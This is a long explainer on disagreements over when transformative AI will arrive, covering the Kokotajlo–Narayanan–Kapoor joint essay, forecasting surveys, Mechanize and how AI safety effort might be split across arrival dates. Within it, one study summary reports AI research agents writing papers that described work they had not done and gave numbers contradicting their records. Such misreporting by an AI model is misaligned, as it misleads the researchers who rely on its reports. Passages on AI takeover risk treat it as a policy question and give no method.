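*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses similar problems in trades between people with different moral views. In one example, two people would each achieve more by working together, but each prefers their own project. They could alternate between the projects each week, and either could stop as soon as the other cheated. This would not help Erin and Liam, who gain only by doing her projects years before his. If they alternated weekly, they would lose effectiveness and get almost nothing in return.

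Ord also suggests that both sides put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break the agreement. A film actor's contract works in much the same way, since a court won't force the actor to perform but can make refusal expensive. Escrow suits Kokotajlo's swap fairly well, because the money would still be valuable if he had to repay. But a referee could check only how many hours he worked, and Shah's objection was that hours spent on someone else's ideas would achieve very little.

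Such a trade also requires what Ord calls counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing without the trade. If five years pass without transformative AI, Erin may decide that Liam was right about the dates and start working on his kind of project. Her repayment would then give him little that he would not have had anyway. Liam could also adopt Erin's view in the second year, in which case she would owe him for work he now wanted to do. Ord thinks this kind of trust is easiest between friends and over periods of about a year, whereas Kokotajlo was proposing a commitment for life.

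If someone had accepted Kokotajlo's offer on the day he posted it, the first five years would have ended in November 2025. He would have owed repayments ever since, although he now expects AI to take over coding at AI companies within two years. Even an honest person would find that promise hard to keep, because he would have to spend part of what he may see as his last useful years on projects designed for a much later date.

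Nobody accepted the swap in the replies, and nobody is known to have made such a trade since. The closest Kokotajlo has come is his 2023 test with Ege Erdil, in which the loser is supposed to change their view instead of giving money or work.

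## Working together despite different timelines: the 2025 joint essay and the founding of Mechanize

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen finished an essay with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect transformative AI much later than Kokotajlo does and argue that AI will change society slowly. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), came out in the magazine *Asterisk*. Unlike the swap of working time Kokotajlo had proposed in 2020, the essay did not require anyone to spend years on work they thought useless.

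### Two views of the long run

The title refers to two works that appeared twelve days apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. It also forecast that progress would accelerate sharply once AI could do AI research by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They think AI may eventually do most cognitive work, much as machines now do most physical work, but they expect this to happen gradually and leave people with plenty to do, such as controlling the AI systems. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

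Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish four stages in how an invention spreads: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. They argue that better models do little to speed up the last two. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

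Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI companies can adopt their own models at once, with little regulation to stop them, so AI could start improving itself long before hospitals or courts had adapted. The resulting superintelligence could then help remove the other obstacles.

The two sides also disagree about how much real-world experience AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test them safely on real roads. Kokotajlo's group replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI could improve much faster if it learned more from each mile. Teenagers do show that faster learning is possible, but they start with about 16 years of experience of seeing and moving around.

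The two sides disagree even about how quickly people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### The workshop and the agreements

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, hosted a two-day workshop. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked there for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the larger group together and wrote the first draft of the essay.

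Much of the agreement depends on what both sides call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, they expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When AI takes over one part of a job, people will move to another part, which will then limit how fast the whole job gets done. Both sides agree that if strong AGI arrives within ten years, the world will not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will then have failed or stopped being useful.

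The group listed eleven agreements in *Asterisk*, often for different reasons:

| Shared position | Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | High scores do not mean that AI can do the job | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research |
| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Reliability will probably take much longer than ten years | Developers will probably fix the problem within ten years, and plausibly within five |
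| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | AI has to learn through slow contact with the real world | It could, but their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Nobody should rely on alignment alone, meaning training AI to share human values | Other ways of controlling AI will help to manage it | Other controls will probably fail against superhuman AI, so alignment is essential |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Openness is useful even if AI never improves itself rapidly | A secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic |

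Both sides also wanted outside audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They opposed giving current AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo's group thought people might later hand some important decisions to AI, once they had rigorous evidence that it was safe.

Cautious wording made some of this agreement easier. One person who gives benchmark saturation a 30% chance and another who gives it 90% can both call it "possible", although a bet between them would look very attractive to both. The workshop is better evidence of agreement than the text, because participants were looking for disputes.

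### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The benchmark forecast looks accurate so far. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems scored so that human experts get 1, AI had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025. A year after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote that AI had made rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Progress on errands is harder to judge. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that personal assistants able to book trips had struggled to attract users in 2025. In the first test by CRUX, a project for which Kapoor and Narayanan have run long, messy evaluations, an AI agent built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's store almost by itself. It cost about $1,000 and made only two errors, daily.dev reports. Two errors might be acceptable to a software developer, but not to a traveller whose flight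 is booked to the wrong city. The joint essay said only that it would not be very surprising if AI still failed at such tasks, so even perfect reliability by 2029 would hardly prove it wrong.

Their forecast about science looks less likely to hold. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the 17-million-line proof, written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

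Alpöge guided Claude's search for this proof from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). But AI has solved hundreds of other open problems. If mathematics counts as science, and a person may choose the problem, the forecast has probably failed more than two years early.

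Other kinds of research have gone much worse for AI:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of their 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.
- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain.
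- Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions from two conference submissions, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when its methods failed.

Kapoor has publicly argued that AI will change things slowly, so it helps that the other two tests support the same conclusion. Some researchers thought a system with tighter controls would have avoided part of the failure in his test. Success can also vary a lot within one company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in one area.

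### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The forecasting site AI Digest ran a much larger test of whether timelines affect short-term forecasts. It recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict AI progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group's median date for HLMI was 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

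Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
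| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to about 24% while the survey was open. Forecasts made before that were much too low and later ones were somewhat too high, so the errors partly cancelled out.

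People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the five benchmarks, the early group had an average accuracy score of −0.014 and the late group 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

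The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st and Larsen 16th of 413 ranked forecasters, so their early dates did not prevent them from making good short-term forecasts. But the survey doesn't show how Narayanan and Kapoor would have done. Half the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so even among the half with later dates, about four in five expected it by 2040.

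Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagreed mainly about what benchmark scores mean for real work, so a bet on next year's scores would not settle their dispute.

### Few bets, but some shared policies

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is even harder to test with a benchmark. They wrote in September 2025 that they expected slow effects even if AI capabilities kept advancing fast, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. A bet would have to be about something like employment or how organizations use AI, where results take longer. They also don't give dates for the distant future. When Kokotajlo's group asked them to describe 2035 or 2045, they replied that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's view.

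A policy can suit both sides without any disagreement about probabilities. Suppose p is the chance that strong AGI arrives within ten years. A person should support a policy when

p × benefit if it arrives + (1 − p) × benefit if it does not > cost

Here are two invented policies, seen by one person who puts p at 5% and another who puts it at 60%:

| Policy | Cost | Benefit if strong AGI arrives | Benefit if not | Expected benefit at 5% | Expected benefit at 60% |
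|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports and audits | 2 | 10 | 3 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| A long pause in AI development | 10 | 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 18 |

Both people should support the audits because the benefits exceed the cost in either future. The pause is worthwhile only if p is above 33%, so they should disagree about it even if they agree on every other number. They could also disagree about how strict the audits should be. The second person would still support a stricter version that cost 5 and brought no extra benefit, but the first would not.

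Agreement about the near future makes such policies easier to design. Both sides expect AI systems that are impressive on tests but unreliable in practice and imperfectly aligned, so they can support the same reporting rules. Narayanan and Kapoor thought common ground on policy mattered more than shared beliefs. They also warned that even the easy measures would be very hard to carry out.

### What both groups said next

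The agreement about strong AGI lasted less than a year. In their update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of something close to strong AGI arriving before 2028 at up to 65%, so at least some of them now expect it before 2029. They called for an urgent pause or slowdown, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo had testified about AI to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

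On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organization, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They want many defences against AI risk, above all a society better able to withstand shocks. They criticize people who rely mainly on slowing AI progress to keep society safe, although they accept that slower change can provide useful time.

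Kapoor and Narayanan have also moved towards one of the other side's main concerns, AI that improves itself. In 2025 they barely discussed it because they thought outside obstacles would limit its effects, though they admitted that its arrival would make their whole argument more likely to be wrong. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

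This has created the kind of near-term disagreement people at the workshop could not find. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace a company's human researchers during 2027, while Kapoor, speaking about his team's test, thought full automation of open-ended research was still a long way off. Kapoor's team plans to repeat such tests regularly. Both sides might therefore accept a price of around 35 for a ticket that pays 100 if AI satisfies both papers' original authors by the end of 2027. The bet would not suit Kapoor if he thought AI could pass the test long before it could run a whole research programme.

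### Mechanize

In April 2025, the same month that *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI can learn whole jobs by trial and error, starting with software engineering. All three came from Epoch, and Barnett and Besiroglu had lost the 2022 bet on AI milestones. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), and he wanted it to happen as fast as possible.

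According to dev.ua, Besiroglu valued Mechanize's potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total wages of the world's workers, and argued that people would become richer even if AI took every job. The company would begin with office work, which does not need robots.

Many people in AI safety were angry. Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Others questioned whether Epoch's research had been helping AI companies all along. Epoch had received money from funders concerned about AI risk, and some critics thought its staff should not use experience gained there to speed up AI. They also feared that training AI to do office work better would make it better at AI research. One critic warned that people whose labour had become worthless would have little protection against whoever controlled the AI.

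Defenders replied that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for years, so they had not betrayed a cause they believed in. Epoch had also produced the research its funders paid for, and Kokotajlo's group had used it in *AI 2027*. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had become more sceptical of AI risk and favoured faster development, though his staff held a range of views. Whether or not the company is good for the world, the accusation of betrayal seems weak unless the founders broke a specific promise, and nobody pointed to one.

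Different timelines explain only a small part of this dispute. Barnett expected transformative AI much earlier than Erdil did, yet they founded Mechanize together. Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's timelines differed at least as much, and they still agreed on several safety policies.

The value of automation and the size of the risk matter more than timelines. Suppose two people expect full automation in 20 years, and a company could bring it forward by one year. Both value the extra year of prosperity at 1 and the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000. They should welcome the company only if losing a year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points. They will disagree about the company if one puts the increase at 0.01 points, for an expected net gain of 0.9, and the other puts it at 1 point, for an expected net loss of 9.

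The date can still matter, because a year of preparation is probably worth more when only three remain than when 30 do. Someone might think that losing a year would add 1 point to the risk with three years left, but 0.05 points with 30 left. At 0.05 points, Mechanize's net benefit is 0.5, so this person could support the company if they accepted Erdil's 2025 timeline and oppose it if they accepted Kokotajlo's.

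Erdil does not seem to reason this way. His timelines have shortened since then, but he has gone to work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI.

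## How to divide the field's effort between early and late arrival

AI safety has few experienced researchers and limited money and political goodwill, so people who disagree about arrival dates have to share them. Toby Ord argued for wide distributions in his March 2026 Forethought essay, where he also said the field should plan its work as a portfolio, with some projects that would be useful if transformative AI comes soon and others that need a decade or more.

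A wide distribution of arrival dates is not a reason to pick whichever date suits you. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't agree until AI is already changing the world. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Ord says the mayor's town needs both an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten.

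Ord accepts that the field should hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He worries that people in AI safety have gone further and are betting on early arrival.

The best split of effort depends on each scenario's probability and its leverage, which is how much difference a unit of work makes if that scenario turns out to be real. If each doubling of the effort aimed at a scenario does the same amount of good in that scenario, each scenario should get a share proportional to its probability times its leverage. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%. If work has twice as much leverage in that case, the weights are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for later arrival, so early arrival should get a third of the effort.

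Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord under the Forethought essay, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. That changes the split a good deal:

| Leverage of early work compared with late work | Share for early arrival at 20% | Share for early arrival at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 50% |
| Twice as high | 33% | 67% |
| Four times as high | 50% | 80% |

Greenblatt concludes that most people should focus on early arrival, which fits the lower half of the right-hand column. But even someone who shares his probability and thinks work on early arrival has four times the leverage should want a fifth of the effort to go to later arrival. The two men also disagree less than they appear to in the table, because AI could automate AI research some time before it meets Ord's definition of transformative AI.

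### What a slow project is worth

Ord hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might come too soon for the book to matter. After it came out, he decided there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first. With Greenblatt's figure, it keeps 50%, assuming the book is useless once AI has automated AI research.

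If p is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, the project is worth choosing over a quick one when

value of slow project × (1 − p) > value of quick project

So the slow project has to be more than 1 / (1 − p) times as good:

| Time needed | Whose forecast | Chance that AI comes first | Value kept | How many times better it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
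| 5 years | Greenblatt | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 15 years | Ord | About 54% | 46% | 2.2 |
| 15 years | Greenblatt | About 86% | 14% | 7 |

The fifteen-year figures in the table are rough. Ord's is interpolated between his median, 12 years away, and his 90% date, 100 years away. Greenblatt gave only two points, 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. His figure rests on the assumption that the wait doubles again between 50% and 75%, to ten years.

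Suppose someone's best quick project is worth 10 and their book would be worth 30 if it came out in time. The book is worth 24 on Ord's forecast and 15 on Greenblatt's, so both would advise writing it. Their forecasts change the book's value by a factor of 1.6, less than the threefold difference between the two projects. If the book needed fifteen years, it would be worth about 14 to Ord and 4 to Greenblatt, and only Ord would still advise writing it.

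Ord says it is not uncommon for a person's best option to be several times better than their second best. His examples include Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members and has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. According to Wiblin, Ord argued in the interview that a loss of 20% or even 50% matters little if a project has 10 or 100 times the impact.

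These examples are all successes, but someone choosing a project has to allow for failure. If one new organization in ten does 20 times as much good as the quick alternative and the other nine do nothing, the average new organization does only twice as much good as the alternative. That is well above Ord's threshold for a five-year project but barely meets Greenblatt's.

Work done now is also worth more because the field is still small. If this doubled the quick project's value, the thresholds for a five-year project would rise to 2.5 and 4. Ord takes this into account when he guesses that, if the best option needs five to ten years, it would remain the best about half the time.

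Long research projects can lose less value than the table suggests. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AIs that do research, which might otherwise have to rely on their own judgement about what to study. If a fifteen-year agenda keeps 30% of its value when AI arrives before it is finished, its expected value on Greenblatt's forecast rises from 14% to 40%, and it needs to be only 2.5 times as good as the quick project to match it in expected value. A book meant to change people's minds before the important decisions would gain much less from being handed over unfinished.

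Ord gave his one-in-five estimate in March and repeated it in July, before METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts before 2028. For them, a five-year project started now keeps at most 35% to 65% of its value, and probably much less once they include the chance of this happening in the following four years.

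### What raises or lowers leverage

Greenblatt gave several reasons to expect more leverage if AI arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem. Designing something useful is also easier for a world that still resembles today's, and he thinks people reason better about concrete, near situations. He also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove.

Other considerations favour later dates, and the most important ones on each side are these:

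| Consideration | Where it raises leverage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Early | Each person makes up a larger share of the total effort |
| Predictability | Early | Today's companies, governments and technology will probably still matter |
| Option value | Early | People who prepare for 2028 can change plans in 2029, but people who prepare for 2040 can't get lost years back |
| Career stage | Late | Today's students and junior staff will have more influence |
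| Work done in sequence | Late | Treaties, movements and research fields need steps that people can't carry out all at once |
| Political openings | Late | A government hostile to regulation may lose office |

The option value argument implies that people should do urgent work now and leave slow work until later. That argument fails for work that has to happen in sequence. If a research field takes ten years to mature and transformative AI arrives in 2038, someone has to start the field by 2028, when they still won't know the arrival date.

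Either early or late arrival can account for more of the total risk. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, but only a 5% chance if it arrives later. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and early arrival accounts for 6 of those 10 percentage points. Someone with these beliefs has good reason to concentrate on early arrival.

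Now suppose the risk of catastrophe is 95% with early arrival and 60% with late arrival. The chance of avoiding it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%, and nearly all of that comes from late arrival. Someone this pessimistic may therefore decide that early arrival is close to hopeless and work on later dates, where success is more likely. But that choice also depends on how much an extra person could change the 95%, which the calculation leaves out.

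Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a step that the usual argument misses. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if people would go on to use their freedom well. The research note compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and two contributors, Mia and Will, estimate how likely a near-best future would be in each case if AI did not take over. Each multiplied four probabilities. Mia's were:

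| If AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains extreme power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| The world avoids other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

(The note prints the last figure as 0.14, but Mia's four estimates multiply to 0.16.) Will's totals were much lower, at 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but they also peaked in 2035. Mia and Will both thought that a sudden intelligence explosion in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and that China would be more likely to lead by 2045.

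By these estimates, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as preventing one in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it is automated in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, but funders probably do not. For work on improving the future after a takeover is avoided, it tentatively favours dates around 2045, because people are more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

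These numbers deserve little weight. Mia and Will wrote that they might have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. The reasoning behind them is more useful, and Greenblatt partly accepted it. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the field's work should aim at better futures, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He did not agree with either claim but said he was very uncertain.

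### Whether the field is hedging or betting

Ord suspects that AI safety already bets on early arrival, because he sees many appeals for urgent work and few for slow work. He isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the whole portfolio. His complaint applies only to specialists. He thinks governments make a bigger mistake by giving early arrival too little attention.

Michael Dickens thinks the specialists are not hedging well either. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists dangers that would remain even if people learned to align AI, including misuse, mass unemployment and a gradual loss of human influence. The usual response is to start a research programme. In reply to Ord, Dickens objected that this assumes there will be time to finish the research, and said he had seen almost no research reports that discussed how to solve their problem if AI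 came early. He would put less effort into alignment and more into delaying AI, since people are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI arrives early.

Ord and Dickens could both be right, because the field may talk constantly about early arrival and still spend much of its time on research that would come too late to help if AI arrives early. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many researchers, or how much money, are meant for each arrival date. Such a count would be hard to make because a test for dangerous behaviour, for example, might be useful in both 2028 and 2038.

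The closest evidence is a February 2026 survey that asked 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields when they expected AGI and what they would prioritize. Their median year for AGI, defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. All the respondents had come to the same invitation-only event, so the result is weak evidence about the wider field, but it suggests that people's expected dates affect how they would divide a budget.

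### Careers and training

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola Jurkovic, December 2024) gives advice for people who expect AGI by the end of 2027. It defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. The advice, which draws partly on workshops with about 50 participants, is to concentrate on what has to happen before AGI and leave the rest to the AI. Jurkovic says that someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to qualify for a job at an AI lab should consider applying to the lab now, and that outside researchers should multiply the value of a project by the chance that a lab would use it.

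Nikola also expected governments to take tight control of AI companies, after which researchers would need security clearances. People should therefore stay out of debt and reduce unnecessary foreign contacts. (When Vasco Grilo offered a bet, the debt was one of the reasons for declining.)

By November 2025 the median had moved closer to 2030, and in February 2026 it was the end of 2029. In 2025, AI had performed somewhat worse and sped up research less than predicted. The expected wait had grown from three years to nearly four in fourteen months.

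Some of the advice does little harm if the forecast date is wrong. Applying early for a better job makes sense whether transformative AI is three years away or ten, and so does Nikola's warning not to ruin one's health by working too hard. Giving up a long project does more harm. A doctoral student with two years left in December 2024 could have finished by now, a year before even the original forecast date.

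Changing plans with every new forecast would also have been a mistake. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why experts had moved their predicted dates later. By the time he published it, they were moving them earlier again. A student who acted on each shift might have left a doctorate in early 2025, returned at the end of the year and left again in 2026.

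Training newcomers raises the same problem for their teachers. Suppose an experienced researcher gives up six months of work to train someone. The newcomer needs two years to become useful and then does half as much per year as the teacher.

- If AI arrives after two years, the newcomer contributes nothing and the teacher has lost six months.
- If it arrives after three years, the newcomer contributes the equivalent of six months and the teacher breaks even.
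- If it arrives after nine years, the newcomer contributes three and a half years, or seven times the cost.

If transformative AI could arrive only in two years or in nine, training others would be worthwhile whenever the chance of nine years was above 14%. But the teacher's own work may matter more if AI comes early. If it matters four times as much in that case, the chance of nine years has to be above 40%. A researcher who puts that chance at 60% should therefore train others, while an equally good teacher who puts it at 30% should focus on their own work.

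Outreach to school and university students takes even longer to have an effect, and Forethought considers it much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same applies to supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may need many years to reach an influential position.

Ord objects to turning such judgements into rules for everyone. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he complains of people who say that nobody should do work that won't have a demonstrable effect within twelve months. That would rule out a year of retraining for someone who could move into AI policy from another profession. His interviewer hasn't heard anyone go quite that far, and suggests that people may be exaggerating out of frustration at how slowly everyone else is moving. Ord agrees that he often interprets such claims this way.

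### How fast to spend money

A donor can wait more easily than a student can, because invested money grows. But money that arrives after transformative AI may be useless for making it safe. If r is the yearly return on investments and h is the yearly chance that the deadline passes, a dollar kept for one more year is worth

(1 + r) × (1 − h)

compared with a dollar spent now. A 20% chance over five years works out at about 4.4% a year, and a 50% chance at about 13%. With a 5% return, a donor with Ord's forecast gets 1.05 × 0.956 = 1.00, and has no reason based on dates alone to hurry or wait. One with Greenblatt's gets 1.05 × 0.87 = 0.91, and loses about 9% of the money's expected value by waiting a year.

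The quality of the available grants can easily matter more than this. Forethought doubts that donors could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, because the field would not have time to hire and train enough people. With more time, donors could build larger organizations and perhaps pay for AI systems that do the work of human safety researchers. If these opportunities raised the value of a grant by more than about 9% a year, even a donor with Greenblatt's forecast could reasonably save.

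Donors are also likely to have the most money if transformative AI arrives early, which is when money is hardest to use. Many supporters of AI safety have invested in leading AI companies, and those investments will probably do best if the companies build transformative AI soon. If it arrives in 2045, other companies may have overtaken them. A donor who wants to have money available for late arrival should therefore sell some of those shares, while one who cares mostly about early arrival has a reason to start funding training and new organizations before the shares rise.

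Total resources could grow a great deal by 2035. The effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply it by 2.1 to 6. That would make today's choices less important if AI arrives in 2035, although other people would probably be spending more by then too.

### How people with different dates can share the work

No one has to prepare for every date. Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that someone is preparing for each plausible arrival period, while individuals do the work they are well placed to do. Wiblin reports that Ord thinks people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and that those with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't abandon it because AI might arrive first.

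Comparative advantage, the idea from trade theory that people gain when each does what they are relatively best at, explains why this works. Here is how much two invented people can produce in a year:

| | Work for early arrival | Work for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, who advises a government | 6 | 3 |
| Tom, who teaches at a university | 1 | 4 |

Priya expects transformative AI to arrive late, and Tom expects it early. If each works on the date they think more likely, together they produce 1 unit of useful work for early arrival and 3 for late arrival. If they swap, they produce 6 and 4. Swapping produces more work for each date, so Priya and Tom should both prefer it whatever they believe about the dates.

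This arrangement avoids the main problem with the swap of working time Kokotajlo proposed in 2020, which was that people would have to spend years on projects that did not suit them. Also, neither Priya nor Tom ends up owing the other any work. If Tom stops doing his share, Priya can reconsider hers.

Two donors can reach a similar arrangement without discussing it. Suppose each has $50 million, and one wants a third of the combined money spent on early arrival while the other wants two-thirds. Each will spend everything on the side they think the other is neglecting, which splits the total evenly. An outsider who saw only one donor's spending would think it was a reckless bet, even though the two donors' combined spending is hedged.

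A single shared budget is harder to manage. If the two donors sit on a committee with $100 million, they have to agree on the split or let one of them decide. They can divide the money and run separate funds, unless the best project costs $80 million. In that case, they may do better to look for something that helps whenever transformative AI arrives, like the policies that Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor supported in their joint essay.

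Public statements also affect everyone. If the best-known people in the field name a year and transformative AI doesn't arrive by then, Ord fears that the public will dismiss the whole community, including those who never believed the date. He expects some of this when 2027 ends, because so many people heard about *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Tom could lose his audience in 2030 because of something Priya's colleagues said in 2025. But if nobody mentioned early dates, governments would have even less reason to prepare. Giving a probability along with the date makes a public backlash less likely, although newspapers may print only the date.

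For similar reasons, Ord warns against giving up principles to please whoever is now in power. Doing so might be tempting if AI will arrive under the current US president, but two presidential elections will have passed by 2035, and the favour of today's government could be an embarrassment by then.

Cooperation is hardest when preparing for one arrival date makes the outcome worse if AI arrives at another. US limits on selling advanced chips to China could preserve an American lead if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to do so, and the controls might have helped it get ahead. Likewise, avoiding Chinese contacts to keep a security clearance is sound advice for a Western researcher on three-year timelines, but Forethought thinks a strong AI safety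 community in China would be especially valuable if AI comes late. The field therefore needs some Western researchers who keep those contacts.

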